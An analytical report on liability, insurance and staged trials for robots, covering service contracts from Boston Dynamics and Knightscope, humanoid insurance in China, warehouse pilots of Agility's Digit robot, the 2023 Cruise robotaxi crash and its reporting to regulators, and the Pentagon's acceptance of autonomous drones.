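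The contract does not directly protect people outside it. An injured visitor never agreed to the liability cap, so they can usually sue both the operator and the manufacturer for the full amount. The indemnities only determine which company reimburses the other. Under terms like those of Boston Dynamics, a manufacturer sued by an injured employee could try to recover the money from the employer.

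If one serious injury would bankrupt both companies, the victim would bear much of the loss. The companies then have too little reason to pay for a safer robot, however carefully they divide the risk between themselves. This is the main argument for requiring operators to carry a minimum amount of liability insurance.

### Paying for the robot's work

In robots as a service, the vendor owns the robot and charges a fee for its use, which usually covers maintenance. A typical Knightscope contract lasts one year, according to the company's *Machine-as-a-Service (MaaS)*. Knightscope repairs its security robots at its own expense unless the customer was negligent or failed to keep them reasonably secure.

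The vendor's ownership does not by itself protect the customer. Boston Dynamics also owns the robots it leases, but its customers bear almost all the risk of loss or damage.

| | Spot purchase | Spot lease | Knightscope subscription |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Customer | Boston Dynamics | Knightscope |
| Who pays if an accident wrecks a robot that had no defect | Customer | Customer | Knightscope, unless the customer was careless |
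| What happens if a defect stops the robot | Repair or replacement for 12 months | Repair or replacement, but rent continues | Repair or replacement, with a credit after 48 hours offline if there is no replacement |
| Cap on the vendor's liability | Robot's price or the last 12 months' payments, whichever is higher | Last 12 months' payments | All fees under the contract, but no cap on the injury indemnity |

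Knightscope's injury indemnity is much better for customers than a capped one, but it covers only harm "directly caused by" the company or its personnel. If a robot knocks someone over with no employee nearby, the two sides could dispute whether Knightscope directly caused the injury. A customer should have the contract state that the indemnity covers harm caused by the robot's own actions.

Service fees can work like a continuing warranty, because a vendor that loses income whenever a robot stops has a reason to keep it working. On a $30,000 annual fee, three days offline would earn the customer a credit of about $250. The effect depends on how the contract measures downtime. Knightscope gives a credit only if the robot is offline for 48 consecutive hours, so a customer whose robot was offline for 40 hours every week would get nothing, despite losing almost a quarter of the service time.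 A vendor would find it harder to avoid a promise of, say, 95% availability each month.

A customer that pays as it goes also risks less money if the vendor goes bankrupt. Under Knightscope's agreement, customers pay for the whole term in advance by default, and monthly billing adds 10%, although Knightscope's sales page offers monthly payments through a finance company at no extra cost. A customer that takes that offer should check whether it must keep paying the finance company if the robot stops working.

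The vendor pays for the robots long before the fees cover their cost. One Chinese manufacturer charges 3,000 yuan a month for a household robot that costs more than 20,000 yuan to build (廖, 2026, *Renting robots, by the month*). It needs about seven months of rent to recover the building cost alone, and it loses money on any robot that breaks beyond repair before then.

### Insuring rented humanoids in China

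China has a growing business in renting out humanoid robots, often for shows and shop openings. At the end of 2025 one rental service charged about 3,000 yuan a day for a basic humanoid and 5,000 for one that dances, according to the Shanghai government's *Shanghai launches nation's first open robot leasing platform* (2025). A rented robot moves between unfamiliar sites, and an annual policy may not suit someone who needs the robot for a weekend.

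In autumn 2025 China Pacific Insurance (CPIC) launched a policy for humanoid robots that covers both damage to the robot and liability for injuries and property damage. Businesses can buy it by the day, week or month, according to (Re)in Asia's *CPIC rolls out China’s first dedicated insurance for humanoid robot applications* (2025). Ping An tied its version to leasing and added liability for product quality and leaked information, according to (Re)in Asia's *Ping An pilots ‘insurance + leasing’ cover for embodied robots in China* (2026).

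Few prices are public. In November 2025 a university business incubator in Hubei province paid PICC about 5,000 yuan ($707) per robot to insure two humanoids for a year. The policy covers damage and third-party liability up to 500,000 yuan, according to the Hangzhou government's *Insurance policy for humanoid robots* (2025). A single repair can cost 30,000 to 300,000 yuan.

That premium looks low. If PICC aims to spend 60% of it on claims, it has 3,000 yuan a year per robot, enough to pay for one of the cheapest repairs every ten years. The incubator planned to let universities and small companies test the robots frequently, which it expected to cause more falls and collisions. A large deductible might make the price adequate, but the deductible isn't public. Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences told TMTPost that robot premiums are artificially low because insurers don't give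 enough weight to how often customers use the machines.

There are hardly any claims to check this against. *机器人租赁火了 保险如何兜住商业化风险？* (冷, 2026) reports that PICC insured an initial batch of more than 470 humanoids for a rental platform in the Yangtze River Delta, with repair cover of up to nearly 400,000 yuan each. In one of the first published claims, PICC paid 5,976.87 yuan after a rental robot fell over and damaged its camera and other parts. The payout for this minor accident was more than a year's premium for one of the Hubei robots.

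Insurers are pricing these policies much as they priced early drone policies. PICC starts from its records on industrial, service and special-purpose robots, then adjusts for how safe the humanoid is, what work it does and what it costs to repair, according to 薛 (2026), in *人形机器人“上保险” 护航具身智能走出实验室*. Ping An's contracts include a clause for regularly reviewing the price against actual losses. That clause makes it safer for Ping An to enter the market early, but a rental company can't be sure what its insurance will cost later.

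The policies also differ in what they cover. PICC's damage cover includes some electrical and cyber incidents. ZhongAn covers collisions, falls and operator mistakes, but excludes cyberattacks, design and manufacturing faults, and missed compulsory maintenance. Its policy covers only the robot, so a customer would need separate insurance for injuries. In Britain, Tokio Marine HCC and Adrian Flux launched home insurance for humanoids that covers malfunctions as well as theft, damage and liability, according to Beinsure's *Tokio Marine HCC launches first humanoid robot home insurance* (2026).

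A customer with both a warranty and insurance may still have to pay for damage. Suppose a design fault makes a robot fall 13 months after delivery. A 12-month warranty has expired, and a policy like ZhongAn's excludes design faults. If the robot fell while the warranty still applied, the manufacturer might blame the floor while the insurer blamed the design, and the customer would need the logs to make either of them pay.

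Liability limits can be small as well. PICC's Suzhou branch sold a policy for delivery robots with a limit of 1 million yuan, about $141,000. That could pay for many ordinary injuries in China, but only 7% of the $2 million judgment in the warehouse illustration. A company exporting robots to the United States would need a much higher limit.

Uptake still seems low. MERICS's *Embodied AI* puts China's 2025 humanoid production at 12,800, and the 470 robots on the rental platform equal about 4% of that. Few customers ask about insurance, so the rental companies have arranged much of it themselves. They own the robots and would otherwise have to pay for most of the damage.

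## Running a trial and deciding when to widen it

A contract can settle who pays when a robot falls, but the logistics company won't know how often its ten robots fall until they work on its own floor. It can find out by running a pilot. Many pilots produce little evidence because nobody wrote down beforehand which decision the pilot was meant to inform.

A trial works much better with a specific question, such as "Should ten robots share the main aisle with our staff next year?", than with "Do the robots work?", which is too vague to settle anything. From the specific question, the company can work out where to run the robots, what to count and which results would mean no.

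For example, GXO, a large logistics contractor, tested Agility Robotics' two-legged robot Digit in a proof-of-concept pilot in late 2023 and then signed a multi-year agreement to use it as a service (Agility Robotics, 2024). Digit began commercial work near Atlanta on 5 June 2024. *Digit Deployed at GXO in Historic Humanoid RAAS Agreement* describes this as the first time a humanoid robot had worked in commercial operations.

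### Stopping a robot that can fall

The robot Digit weighed 85 kg in early 2025, according to ITPro's *Can robots work safely alongside humans?* It balances constantly, so an emergency stop that only cut its power could make it fall on the person who pressed the button.

Agility Robotics learned partly through use how to stop its humanoid robot Digit safely. Early Digits had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but this created a new hazard because, as the company admits, the robot fell when communication with the controller failed. Agility later put a safety computer inside the robot, which can intervene if the main software produces a bad decision. It also added a controlled stop, which keeps the motors powered until the robot has stopped without falling over, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its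 humanoid robot Digit*.

Agility decided that even this was not enough to protect people nearby, so Digit has worked in a cell that people do not enter while the robot is moving. A barrier is the right safeguard for the first stage of a pilot because it still works when the software fails. But a trial behind a barrier provides no direct evidence of how the robots behave around people.

Other warehouse robots don't fill that gap. Melonee Wise, then Agility's chief product officer, told Tech Briefs (2025) that wheeled mobile robots stay safe by keeping their distance from everything, whereas a humanoid is useful because it touches things. She said no humanoid was yet "cooperatively safe", meaning able to work safely in the same space as people, though not on the same objects.

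Barriers are expensive, and Agility's Daniel Diez told Claims Journal that a warehouse cannot hold 150 robots if each needs its own plexiglass enclosure. The manufacturer therefore has a strong commercial reason to remove the barriers, and a buyer should expect pressure to do it early.

The company should write down the pilot's other limits, including which loads, shifts and parts of the floor it covers. ISO's draft standard for balancing robots, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, leaves out some workplace hazards, such as those of freezer work, so a company with a cold store should keep the robots out of it or test them there separately.

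### What Digit's work at GXO measured

By November 2025, Agility Robotics' robot Digit had moved more than 100,000 totes, or plastic bins, at GXO's site in Flowery Branch, Georgia, according to the company's announcement *Digit Moves Over 100,000 Totes in Commercial Deployment* (2025). The announcement gives no figures for operating hours, falls or injuries.

The number of totes suggests that the safety record could be small. Digit moved 66 totes an hour at a trade show in 2025, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* (2025). At that speed, one robot could move 100,000 totes in about 1,500 hours. By the rule of three, 1,500 hours without a serious incident would exclude only rates above about one per 500 hours. The robots at GXO may have been slower and therefore worked longer, but an outsider can't tell from the tote count.

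Output figures can also be hard to compare. Automation World reported in July 2025 that Digit had moved more than 300,000 orders at GXO. Four months later, Agility celebrated moving 100,000 totes. Presumably one tote can hold several orders.

Wise put Digit's success rate at 98% to 100%. At 66 cycles an hour, a 2% failure rate would mean someone has to deal with about ten failures in an eight-hour shift. Each failure may bring a person into the cell, so the failure rate affects safety as well as staffing.

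Agility Robotics says that long deployments like this one are proving "the viability of safe human-robot teaming". These deployments are decent evidence that Digit can do useful work for months, but weak evidence about teaming, since the robots worked behind barriers.

In Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026), Daniele Pucci, who runs the humanoid maker, distinguishes between a machine that is clever on average and one that is safe in the worst case. Totes per hour is an average, so to learn about the worst cases, the logistics company should log every fall, dropped load, emergency stop and near miss, together with the software version and what people were doing nearby. It should also record each time someone helps a robot or enters its cell.

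### What a year with ten robots can show

Suppose the ten robots work eight hours a day for 250 days:

10 × 8 × 250 = 20,000 hours

If there is no serious incident in the pilot's 20,000 hours, the 95% upper bound on the rate is 3/20,000, or 1.5 per 10,000 hours. To show that the rate is below 1 per 10,000 hours, a company would need 30,000 hours without a serious incident, which means running the pilot for another six months or starting with 15 robots. One serious incident in the 20,000 hours would raise the bound to about 2.4 per 10,000.

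The pilot is much better at measuring common events. If the robots fall once every 500 hours on average, the company should see about 40 falls. A count of 40 would put the true rate between one fall per 370 hours and one per 700.

The company can use the fall rate to estimate injuries. Suppose that in a shared aisle somebody would be within reach of a robot 5% of the time, and that one in ten falls with somebody in reach would cause a serious injury:

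(1/500) × 0.05 × 0.1 = 1/100,000

A rate of one serious injury per 100,000 hours is far too low for the pilot to confirm by counting injuries. Ten robots would cause about one every five years. If the company expanded to 150 robots, each working the same hours, it could expect three a year. It might reasonably accept one injury every five years but not three a year, even though each robot would be as dangerous as before.

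The most doubtful assumption in the estimate is that robots fall equally often whether or not people are near. The Digit 5, the version designed to work without barriers, is meant to stop or sit down when someone gets too close, and it could lose its balance doing either. If a robot is four times as likely to fall near a person, the injury rate is four times as high as estimated, and no amount of testing behind a barrier will reveal this. The pilot therefore has to include people at some point, starting with a few who are trained and have extra protection.

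### When to stop and when to widen

The company should agree on a stopping rule before the first robot arrives. Some events should stop the pilot at once, such as a serious injury, a robot leaving its permitted area or an emergency stop that doesn't work. The rule can also limit the number of falls per month. The site's safety engineer should apply the rule, because the project manager's budget and reputation depend on the pilot.

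The rule for widening the trial needs just as much care. Letting a company expand as soon as it has one quarter without a serious incident is nearly useless as a test. Suppose ten robots would cause an average of two serious incidents a year. They have a 61% chance (e^(−0.5)) of getting through any given quarter without one, and a 98% chance of having at least one such quarter in a year. If the company requires the whole year to be free of serious incidents, these robots have only a 14% chance of passing, while robots that are ten times safer would pass 82% of the time.

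It also helps to change one thing at a time, so that if the results get worse, the company can tell why. For the warehouse, the stages might look like this:

| Stage | Evidence needed before it starts |
|---|---|
| Two robots behind barriers | The stop controls work in repeated tests on this floor, with the robot loaded and unloaded |
| Ten robots behind barriers, on all shifts | The engineer can explain every fall so far |
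| Two robots in the aisle with trained staff and a supervisor holding a stop control | The fall rate is below the agreed level, and the robots stop for dummies that are crouching or half hidden |
| Ten robots in the aisle on normal shifts | Near misses are rare and not increasing, and the insurer has agreed in writing |
| A second warehouse | The engineer has inspected the new site and tested whatever differs from the first |

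A major software update should send the robots back at least one stage until the company has repeated the relevant tests.

Agility is preparing safeguards that would suit the later stages. It is working with FORT Robotics on a handheld stop control and on systems that detect people beyond the range of the robot's own sensors, according to *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026). Sensors on the walls could detect someone coming round a corner before the robot does. Given what happened to the earlier Digits, the company would still have to test what happens when the link between these sensors and the robot fails.

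### The test laboratory and the unfinished standard

An outside inspection can provide some of the evidence for a stage of a trial. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, recognises private laboratories that test equipment. Agility Robotics' *Beyond the Hype* reports that the company's Digit robot passed a field inspection by one of these laboratories at an unnamed customer's e-commerce warehouse. Such an inspection checks for mechanical hazards, electric shock hazards and dangers in how people and the machine interact.

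An outside laboratory recognised by OSHA examined the robot Digit at the site where it was working, but the result applies only to that site. Agility Robotics goes too far in concluding that Digit is now "insurable, and regulatory-approved", because OSHA does not approve the robot and each insurer decides for itself what it will insure.

"We need a way for insurers to understand the risk they are underwriting," Agility's co-founder Jonathan Hurst said in Stacker's *Before AI robots enter your home, they're learning to work in warehouses*, an article produced by the cloud computing company Nebius. Hurst thinks the best way is a standard that the whole industry agrees on, and Agility is also building a certification scheme for insurers to use. A common test would save each underwriter from inventing its own, but underwriters should check how much say Agility had in setting the pass mark.

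That standard, ISO 25785-1, will not be ready soon. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* reports that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would mean publication around mid-2028. The committee draft still has to go through wider comment and voting. The standard had no publication date in September 2026, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), which also summarises a trade guide's review of five ISO documents relevant to humanoids and legged robots, none of them published.

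The Digit 5 is due to ship in 2027, so its first buyers will probably have to decide whether to let it work near people before the standard exists. Plans for this kind of robot have tended to be optimistic. Agility's chief executive, Peggy Johnson, told ITPro in early 2025 that the company had "solved" working outside the cell and would demonstrate it that year. Agility unveiled the Digit 5 in September 2026. The company has $300 million in orders for the robot, which depend on reaching contractual milestones, according to Agility Robotics' *Agility Opens New Fremont Facility to Accelerate Physical AI Development*.

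European buyers have the added problem that manufacturers will not have a finished standard for showing that a walking humanoid complies with the EU's new Machinery Regulation when it begins to apply on 20 January 2027. Agility plans to expand in Europe early that year. Le Fil Robotique advises buyers to define where the robot will work, and with whom, before talking to a manufacturer, because the same robot can fall under different standards depending on its use. China is trying to move faster, with a draft government plan that calls for at least 100 humanoid standards by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026).

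Until such standards exist, users bear the risk of injuries and damage when robots fall, according to AgriTechTomorrow's *International robotic safety conference 2025* (2026). A contract can move some of that risk to the manufacturer.

### California's permits and the Cruise crash

California requires self-driving car companies to widen their trials in stages. The Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. The California Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry passengers and charge them.

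The permits come with operating limits. In June 2022 the commission allowed Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, to charge for driverless rides in parts of San Francisco from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., at up to 30 mph and not in heavy rain or fog. In August 2023 it let Cruise and Waymo charge for rides throughout the city at any hour, despite complaints from city officials that the cars had obstructed emergency crews. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and Cruise halved its fleet at the DMV's request.

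On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her too, and stopped with her underneath. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car then tried to pull over, which was meant as a safeguard after a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

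Cruise met the DMV the next day. The DMV said Cruise showed it video only up to the first stop, and that it learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise insisted it had played the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing all of it, and that Cruise's staff knew about the dragging but did not mention it. Cruise also left the dragging out of its early written reports to NHTSA. It later admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

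The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise paused its driverless service in other states two days later. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. The DMV could end the California service immediately because Cruise needed the permits to operate there legally, but the DMV took three weeks to act, partly because it did not have the full video until 13 October.

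A longer trial might not have revealed the fault. When Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software, it estimated that the fault could lead to a crash with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about 5 million miles without a driver, which at those rates gives a 5% to 39% chance of such a crash. An engineer could have found the problem far more cheaply by asking what the car should do when a person is underneath it, then testing whether it does that on a track with a dummy.

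Minimum test distances have the same weakness. In 2025 the DMV proposed requiring at least 50,000 miles of testing at each stage for cars. Driving 50,000 miles without a serious crash would rule out only serious-crash rates above about one per 17,000 miles. That is enough to screen out very bad software, but it is weak evidence of whether a car is as safe as a human driver.

The logistics company can avoid the DMV's position by making access to evidence a condition of the pilot. The manufacturer should hand over the complete logs and video within a day of any serious incident, and the safety engineer should review them without waiting for the manufacturer's presentation.

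### How a pilot misleads

Manufacturers prefer to begin at easy sites. Agility Robotics says it started in industry because it could make and check assumptions about the people and spaces there. Starting at easy sites is a sensible way to avoid hurting anyone, but the results will look better than they would at a typical site. If the logistics company has 20 suitable warehouses, it could let the manufacturer choose the first trial site, then select the second itself at random.

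Demonstrations are even more selective. Koetsier (2026) points out in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* that a polished demonstration reveals nothing about the rare, ambiguous situations that determine whether a robot is safe. Koetsier cites Erikk Cass of iMerit, who wants manufacturers to show how they learn from every failure. Cass has a commercial interest, since iMerit sells data services to AI developers, but the request is reasonable. A buyer can ask for the last ten failures and what the manufacturer changed after each one.

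People may also be helping the machine remotely. In November 2023 The New York Times reported that Cruise's staff intervened to help its cars every 2.5 to five miles. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said the cars were getting remote help 2% to 4% of the time. Remote help can make a system safer, but a buyer who doesn't know about it will overestimate what the machine can do alone and underestimate the cost of expanding. If each warehouse robot needs two minutes of help an hour, one person can easily look after ten. But 150 robots would keep five people busy all the time, and a robot that needed help might still have to wait in the aisle.

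Sometimes a company decides to expand before the trial results arrive. Cruise was aiming for $1 billion of revenue in 2025, which it could reach only by growing very quickly. A warehouse manager who has ordered 150 robots and let the old staff go will find it hard to conclude that the pilot failed. The company can avoid this by taking an option on more robots instead of ordering them, and by keeping enough people and equipment to run the warehouse without robots. If it places an order, the order's milestones should include the fall rate and the tests around people as well as totes per hour.

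## Accepting autonomous systems into military service

The logistics company needs its insurer's agreement before the warehouse robots move into the main aisle, but an army that wants to give its soldiers a new attack drone has no insurer to ask. Governments rarely buy commercial insurance for military equipment because they own so much of it that losses tend to even out, and taxes can cover a bad year. If a drone hits a $5 million radar by mistake, the government pays to replace it. Like a robotaxi company that self-insures, the government saves money on premiums, but no outsider with money at stake has to assess what the drone's failures might cost.

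### An official signs for the remaining risk

In the United States, part of the insurer's role falls to a named official, who must formally accept each risk that remains in a new military system. Under MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's standard for system safety, engineers first list the system's hazards, reduce them as far as they can, and rate the severity and probability of what is left. If a remaining hazard could kill someone, its probability determines which official must accept the risk.

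| Chance of a fatal accident over one item's life | Risk level | Who can accept it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 or more | High | The service's top acquisition official |
| From 1 in 1,000,000 up to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | The executive in charge of a group of programmes |
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Medium | The programme manager |

A representative of the troops who will use the system must also agree before anyone accepts a high or serious risk.

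A risk rating for one item may not show how large the total risk is across a fleet. Suppose each drone has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing one of its own operators. That risk is rated only "serious", but a military that buys 60,000 of the drones should expect six deaths. The official needs to see both the risk per drone and the expected total before signing.

The standard acknowledges that engineers can't use past records to estimate how often new software will fail, so it sets the amount of analysis and testing by how much harm the software could do and how much control it has. Software that runs a deadly function with no chance for a person to intervene needs the most analysis and testing, including a review of the code. Car insurers have the same problem with self-driving software, but they can respond by charging more.

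Requiring one official to sign off on a weapon gives that person a strong reason to read the file, and lets investigators identify who approved it if something goes wrong. The official can also see classified test results and order design changes, which few insurers could do. But the official risks a career rather than money, works for the organisation that wants the weapon, and may have changed jobs by the time it fails.

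### How one drone reached the troops

The Archer is a small attack drone made by Neros Technologies, a Californian start-up founded in 2023. A pilot flies it by watching its camera feed and crashes it into the target, so each one makes a single combat flight.

Drone Dominance, a Pentagon programme to buy cheap attack drones in bulk, called for 30,000 drones at $5,000 each in its first phase, according to the U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*. The drones also could not contain certain Chinese parts that Congress has barred the military from buying.

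To help units find drones that meet such rules, the Pentagon keeps a list called Blue UAS. Its reviewers look for banned parts and cybersecurity weaknesses. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the military, started the list in 2020, and in July 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its transfer to the agency that manages defence contracts. A drone's place on the list is useful evidence about its supply chain and data security, but weak evidence that it flies reliably or is safe near people. The list now matters to civilian buyers too, because in January 2026 the Federal Communications Commission exempted listed drones, until the end of the year, from its ban on new foreign models.

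The Pentagon often buys new technology through prototype agreements, which avoid most of the usual procurement rules. If it chose the company competitively and the prototype succeeds, it can order production quantities from that company without a new competition. This saves time and attracts start-ups that can't afford a long tender. However, the company may not face a competitor again after the prototype trial, so the agreement should define success before the trial and include safety in the definition.

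Developmental testing comes next. Engineers check whether a drone meets its specification, for instance whether its fuze stays safe after a fall. In operational testing, ordinary troops use the drone in realistic conditions. Before soldiers handle a new weapon in a test, the Army's test command issues a safety release, which lists the known hazards and any restrictions, such as how far to stand from an armed drone.

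In the first Drone Dominance trial, about 100 service members flew each company's drone in simulated combat after only two hours of training on it, according to DroneXL (2026). Short training is a good way to expose a drone that only experts can fly, but testers still know little about how the drone might fail. The Archer drone came second with a score of 87.5, and the Pentagon ordered 2,400, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase 1*.

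Neros delivered all its drones by early July 2026, but government inspectors must also accept the goods before a purchase is complete. *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (Roblin, 2026) reported that in late August the Drone Dominance programme's website still marked every drone delivered by three other makers as "Pending inspection". Inspectors may have found bad components, or the paperwork may have been slow.

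Before fielding equipment widely, the Army normally issues a materiel release confirming that it is safe and that units can maintain it. In urgent cases it can release equipment with known shortcomings if the receiving commander accepts them. By September 2026, marines were launching Archers near Okinawa.

Larger systems go through more stages. The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft are uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside fighters. Anduril's version took part in a live-fire test in July 2026, and General Atomics' version later fired an air-to-air missile over the Mojave Desert. A validation event was due in December, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026).

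### Which weapons need senior approval

Directive 3000.09 adds a separate check for autonomous weapons, which it defines as those that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The head of policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the research chief for the first and the acquisition chief for the second. According to AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, the rule also applies to some modifications of existing weapons.

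For the first approval, the developer must show that the design lets people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapon must also stay within the time and area its commander intended or, if it can't, stop or request operator input. For the second approval, realistic tests must show that the weapon works and that operators understand its controls. Both stages include a legal review. The directive sets no maximum failure rate or minimum number of tests, so approval depends heavily on how demanding the reviewers are.

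Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, are among the kinds exempt from senior review. Neros describes its Archer AI drone as flying itself to an "operator-selected target", so on that description it would be exempt. A software update that let the drone choose among vehicles in an area would remove this exemption, even if the drone looked the same. Somebody therefore has to recheck the classification after each major update.

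Supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attack are also exempt, because a missile may arrive before anyone can approve a shot. The reason is sensible, but these weapons can make fatal mistakes. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The battery's crew had little time to decide and fired, killing both airmen.

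In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review but not the legal review. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping the waiver and leaving key terms ambiguous. Breaking Defense found that the 2023 revision imposed no major new limits, although it grew from 15 pages to 24 and added a flow chart for officials.

By March 2019 the Pentagon had not required any weapon to go through the senior review, and in 2023 it would not say whether that had changed, according to DefenseScoop (2023). The rule may still have had an effect, since developers could have kept a person in control to avoid the review. But outsiders can't tell how strict the reviewers are. Congress has since asked for more information. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* describes a provision on notification of waivers that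 extends an earlier reporting requirement to legal reviews.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump's June order, set the early September deadline for updating the directive and requires a review every year after that, so anyone preparing a weapon for approval should check whether a newer text has replaced the one from January 2023. The order also asked for standard methods of testing AI within 120 days. It requires the government to ensure that no company can disable a military AI system without federal approval. A seller could not reserve the power to switch off such a system without that approval, as Boston Dynamics does with its Spot robot. The order followed a dispute with the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's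 *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

### Replicator and its successor

Replicator, launched in August 2023, was the Pentagon's first attempt to field thousands of autonomous systems. It set a two-year deadline, but the military had received only hundreds by then.

The trials also revealed dangers to the people running them. During a Navy test off California in the summer of 2025, one drone boat stalled and another ran into it. A few weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. Expanding those trials without explaining both accidents would have been the mistake that the warehouse's stopping rule is meant to prevent.

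The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group replaced Replicator in late 2025 and had a budget of $225 million. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon requested about $54 billion for the group, 240 times as much, according to CSIS. In July 2026 Hegseth also ordered the creation of a portfolio manager for unmanned systems who would report directly to top leadership (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). In October he proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. An internal memo two months later set deadlines for organising it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

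### Competing before the orders arrive

Under the Drone Dominance program, companies must compete in trials called Gauntlets before the Pentagon decides how many drones to buy from each. The program ran two Gauntlets in 2026.

| | Gauntlet 1, February to March | Gauntlet 2, late summer |
|---|---|---|
| Companies taking part | 25 | 19, with 23 drone models |
| Companies that won places | 11 | 9 |
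| Planned purchase | About 30,000 drones | About 60,000 drones |
| Long-distance result | 24% of drones reached 10 km | All 11 models tested reached 15 km |

The second trial also tested the drones in confined spaces. Neros won that part, and Perennial Autonomy won the long-range part. The Pentagon ordered 14,000 drones from Neros and 8,000 from Perennial (Terrill, 2026, *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition*).

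This is a much better basis for buying than brochures and promises, because troops fly the product themselves and a company that loses can return with a better one six months later. XTEND, Vector and Swarm Defense won no orders in March but all made the September leaderboards, while Skycutter fell from first place to fourth in the long-range part and missed the leaderboard for confined spaces. The March losers may have improved quickly, the tasks may have suited them better, or luck may have had a large effect. Officials described the first ranking as a "snapshot" and not a list of the country's best drones (DefenseScoop, 2026).

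The improvement in range is probably real, but the published figures make it look easier to measure than it is. The 24% refers to drones in the first trial, while the second result refers to models. A model could count as having reached 15 km even if some of its drones crashed on the way.

The trials are weak evidence about rare accidents. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reports that operators flew 1,858 sorties in Gauntlet 2, an average of 81 per model. By the rule of three, 81 flights without a dangerous failure would exclude only failure rates above about one in 27. A model that endangered its own crew once in 1,000 flights would have a 92% chance of completing 81 flights without such a failure. If all 60,000 drones were that dangerous and each flew once, the military could expect 60 such failures.

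Production has been harder than testing. The Pentagon wanted all the Gauntlet 1 drones within four and a half months. More than five months after the trial, only three of the 11 companies had finished, and together they had all delivered 13,440 of the 22,320 drones on the programme's tracker (about 60%). The tracker's total is itself well below the 30,000 that officials said they had ordered. Roblin blames a shortage of motors, batteries and other parts that don't come from China. When a maker has to change suppliers to meet a deadline, the drone it delivers may differ from the one the troops tested. Inspectors should compare the two and repeat any test whose result a new part could affect.

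The Pentagon now plans to buy fewer drones, at a higher price, than it first intended. It originally planned to buy about 340,000 and get the price down to $2,300 each. By June 2026 its stated goal was more than 200,000 drones by 2027, at about $3,000 each. Officials say the Gauntlet 2 drones are cheaper than the first batch, but Neros has won roughly $100 million of orders through the programme. Even if that covers all 18,400 of its drones in both rounds, including a bonus order of 2,000, it comes to more than $5,400 each, though the total may include spare parts or control equipment. In an earlier, separate purchase, the Marine Corps paid Neros about $2,125 per drone.

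In October the programme moved on to drones that drop bombs. Swarm Defense built its prototypes in under three weeks, according to Shephard's *Pentagon’s bomber UAV trials test how fast industry can respond*. Unlike a one-way drone, a bomber may return to its crew with a bomb that failed to release, and three weeks is very little time to find out how often that happens.

### Cuts to the independent test office

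Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to judge major weapons independently of the services buying them. POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* traces the office's origin to deadly malfunctions of the M16 rifle in combat and the failure of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. By law, the office must report on a major programme's operational tests before full production can begin. CBS News describes this as a sign-off, but the Pentagon can go ahead even if the report is unfavourable.

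In May 2025 Hegseth ordered cuts to the office, calling much of its work "redundant". Its authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, according to the Office of Senator Warren (2026). By January 2026 the number had risen to 45, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit for Congress. The part of the office that covers land warfare had 19 posts before the cuts and five in January.

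The office oversaw 173 programmes in fiscal 2025, down from 265 in fiscal 2024. Some of the removed programmes had ended or merged, so the drop overstates the loss of scrutiny. The office's coverage of fast-track programmes is more worrying. It received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand that work, but by February 2026 it oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 fast-track programmes, according to Military Times (2026). Staff told GAO that the services could use the fast track to avoid some operational and live-fire tests.

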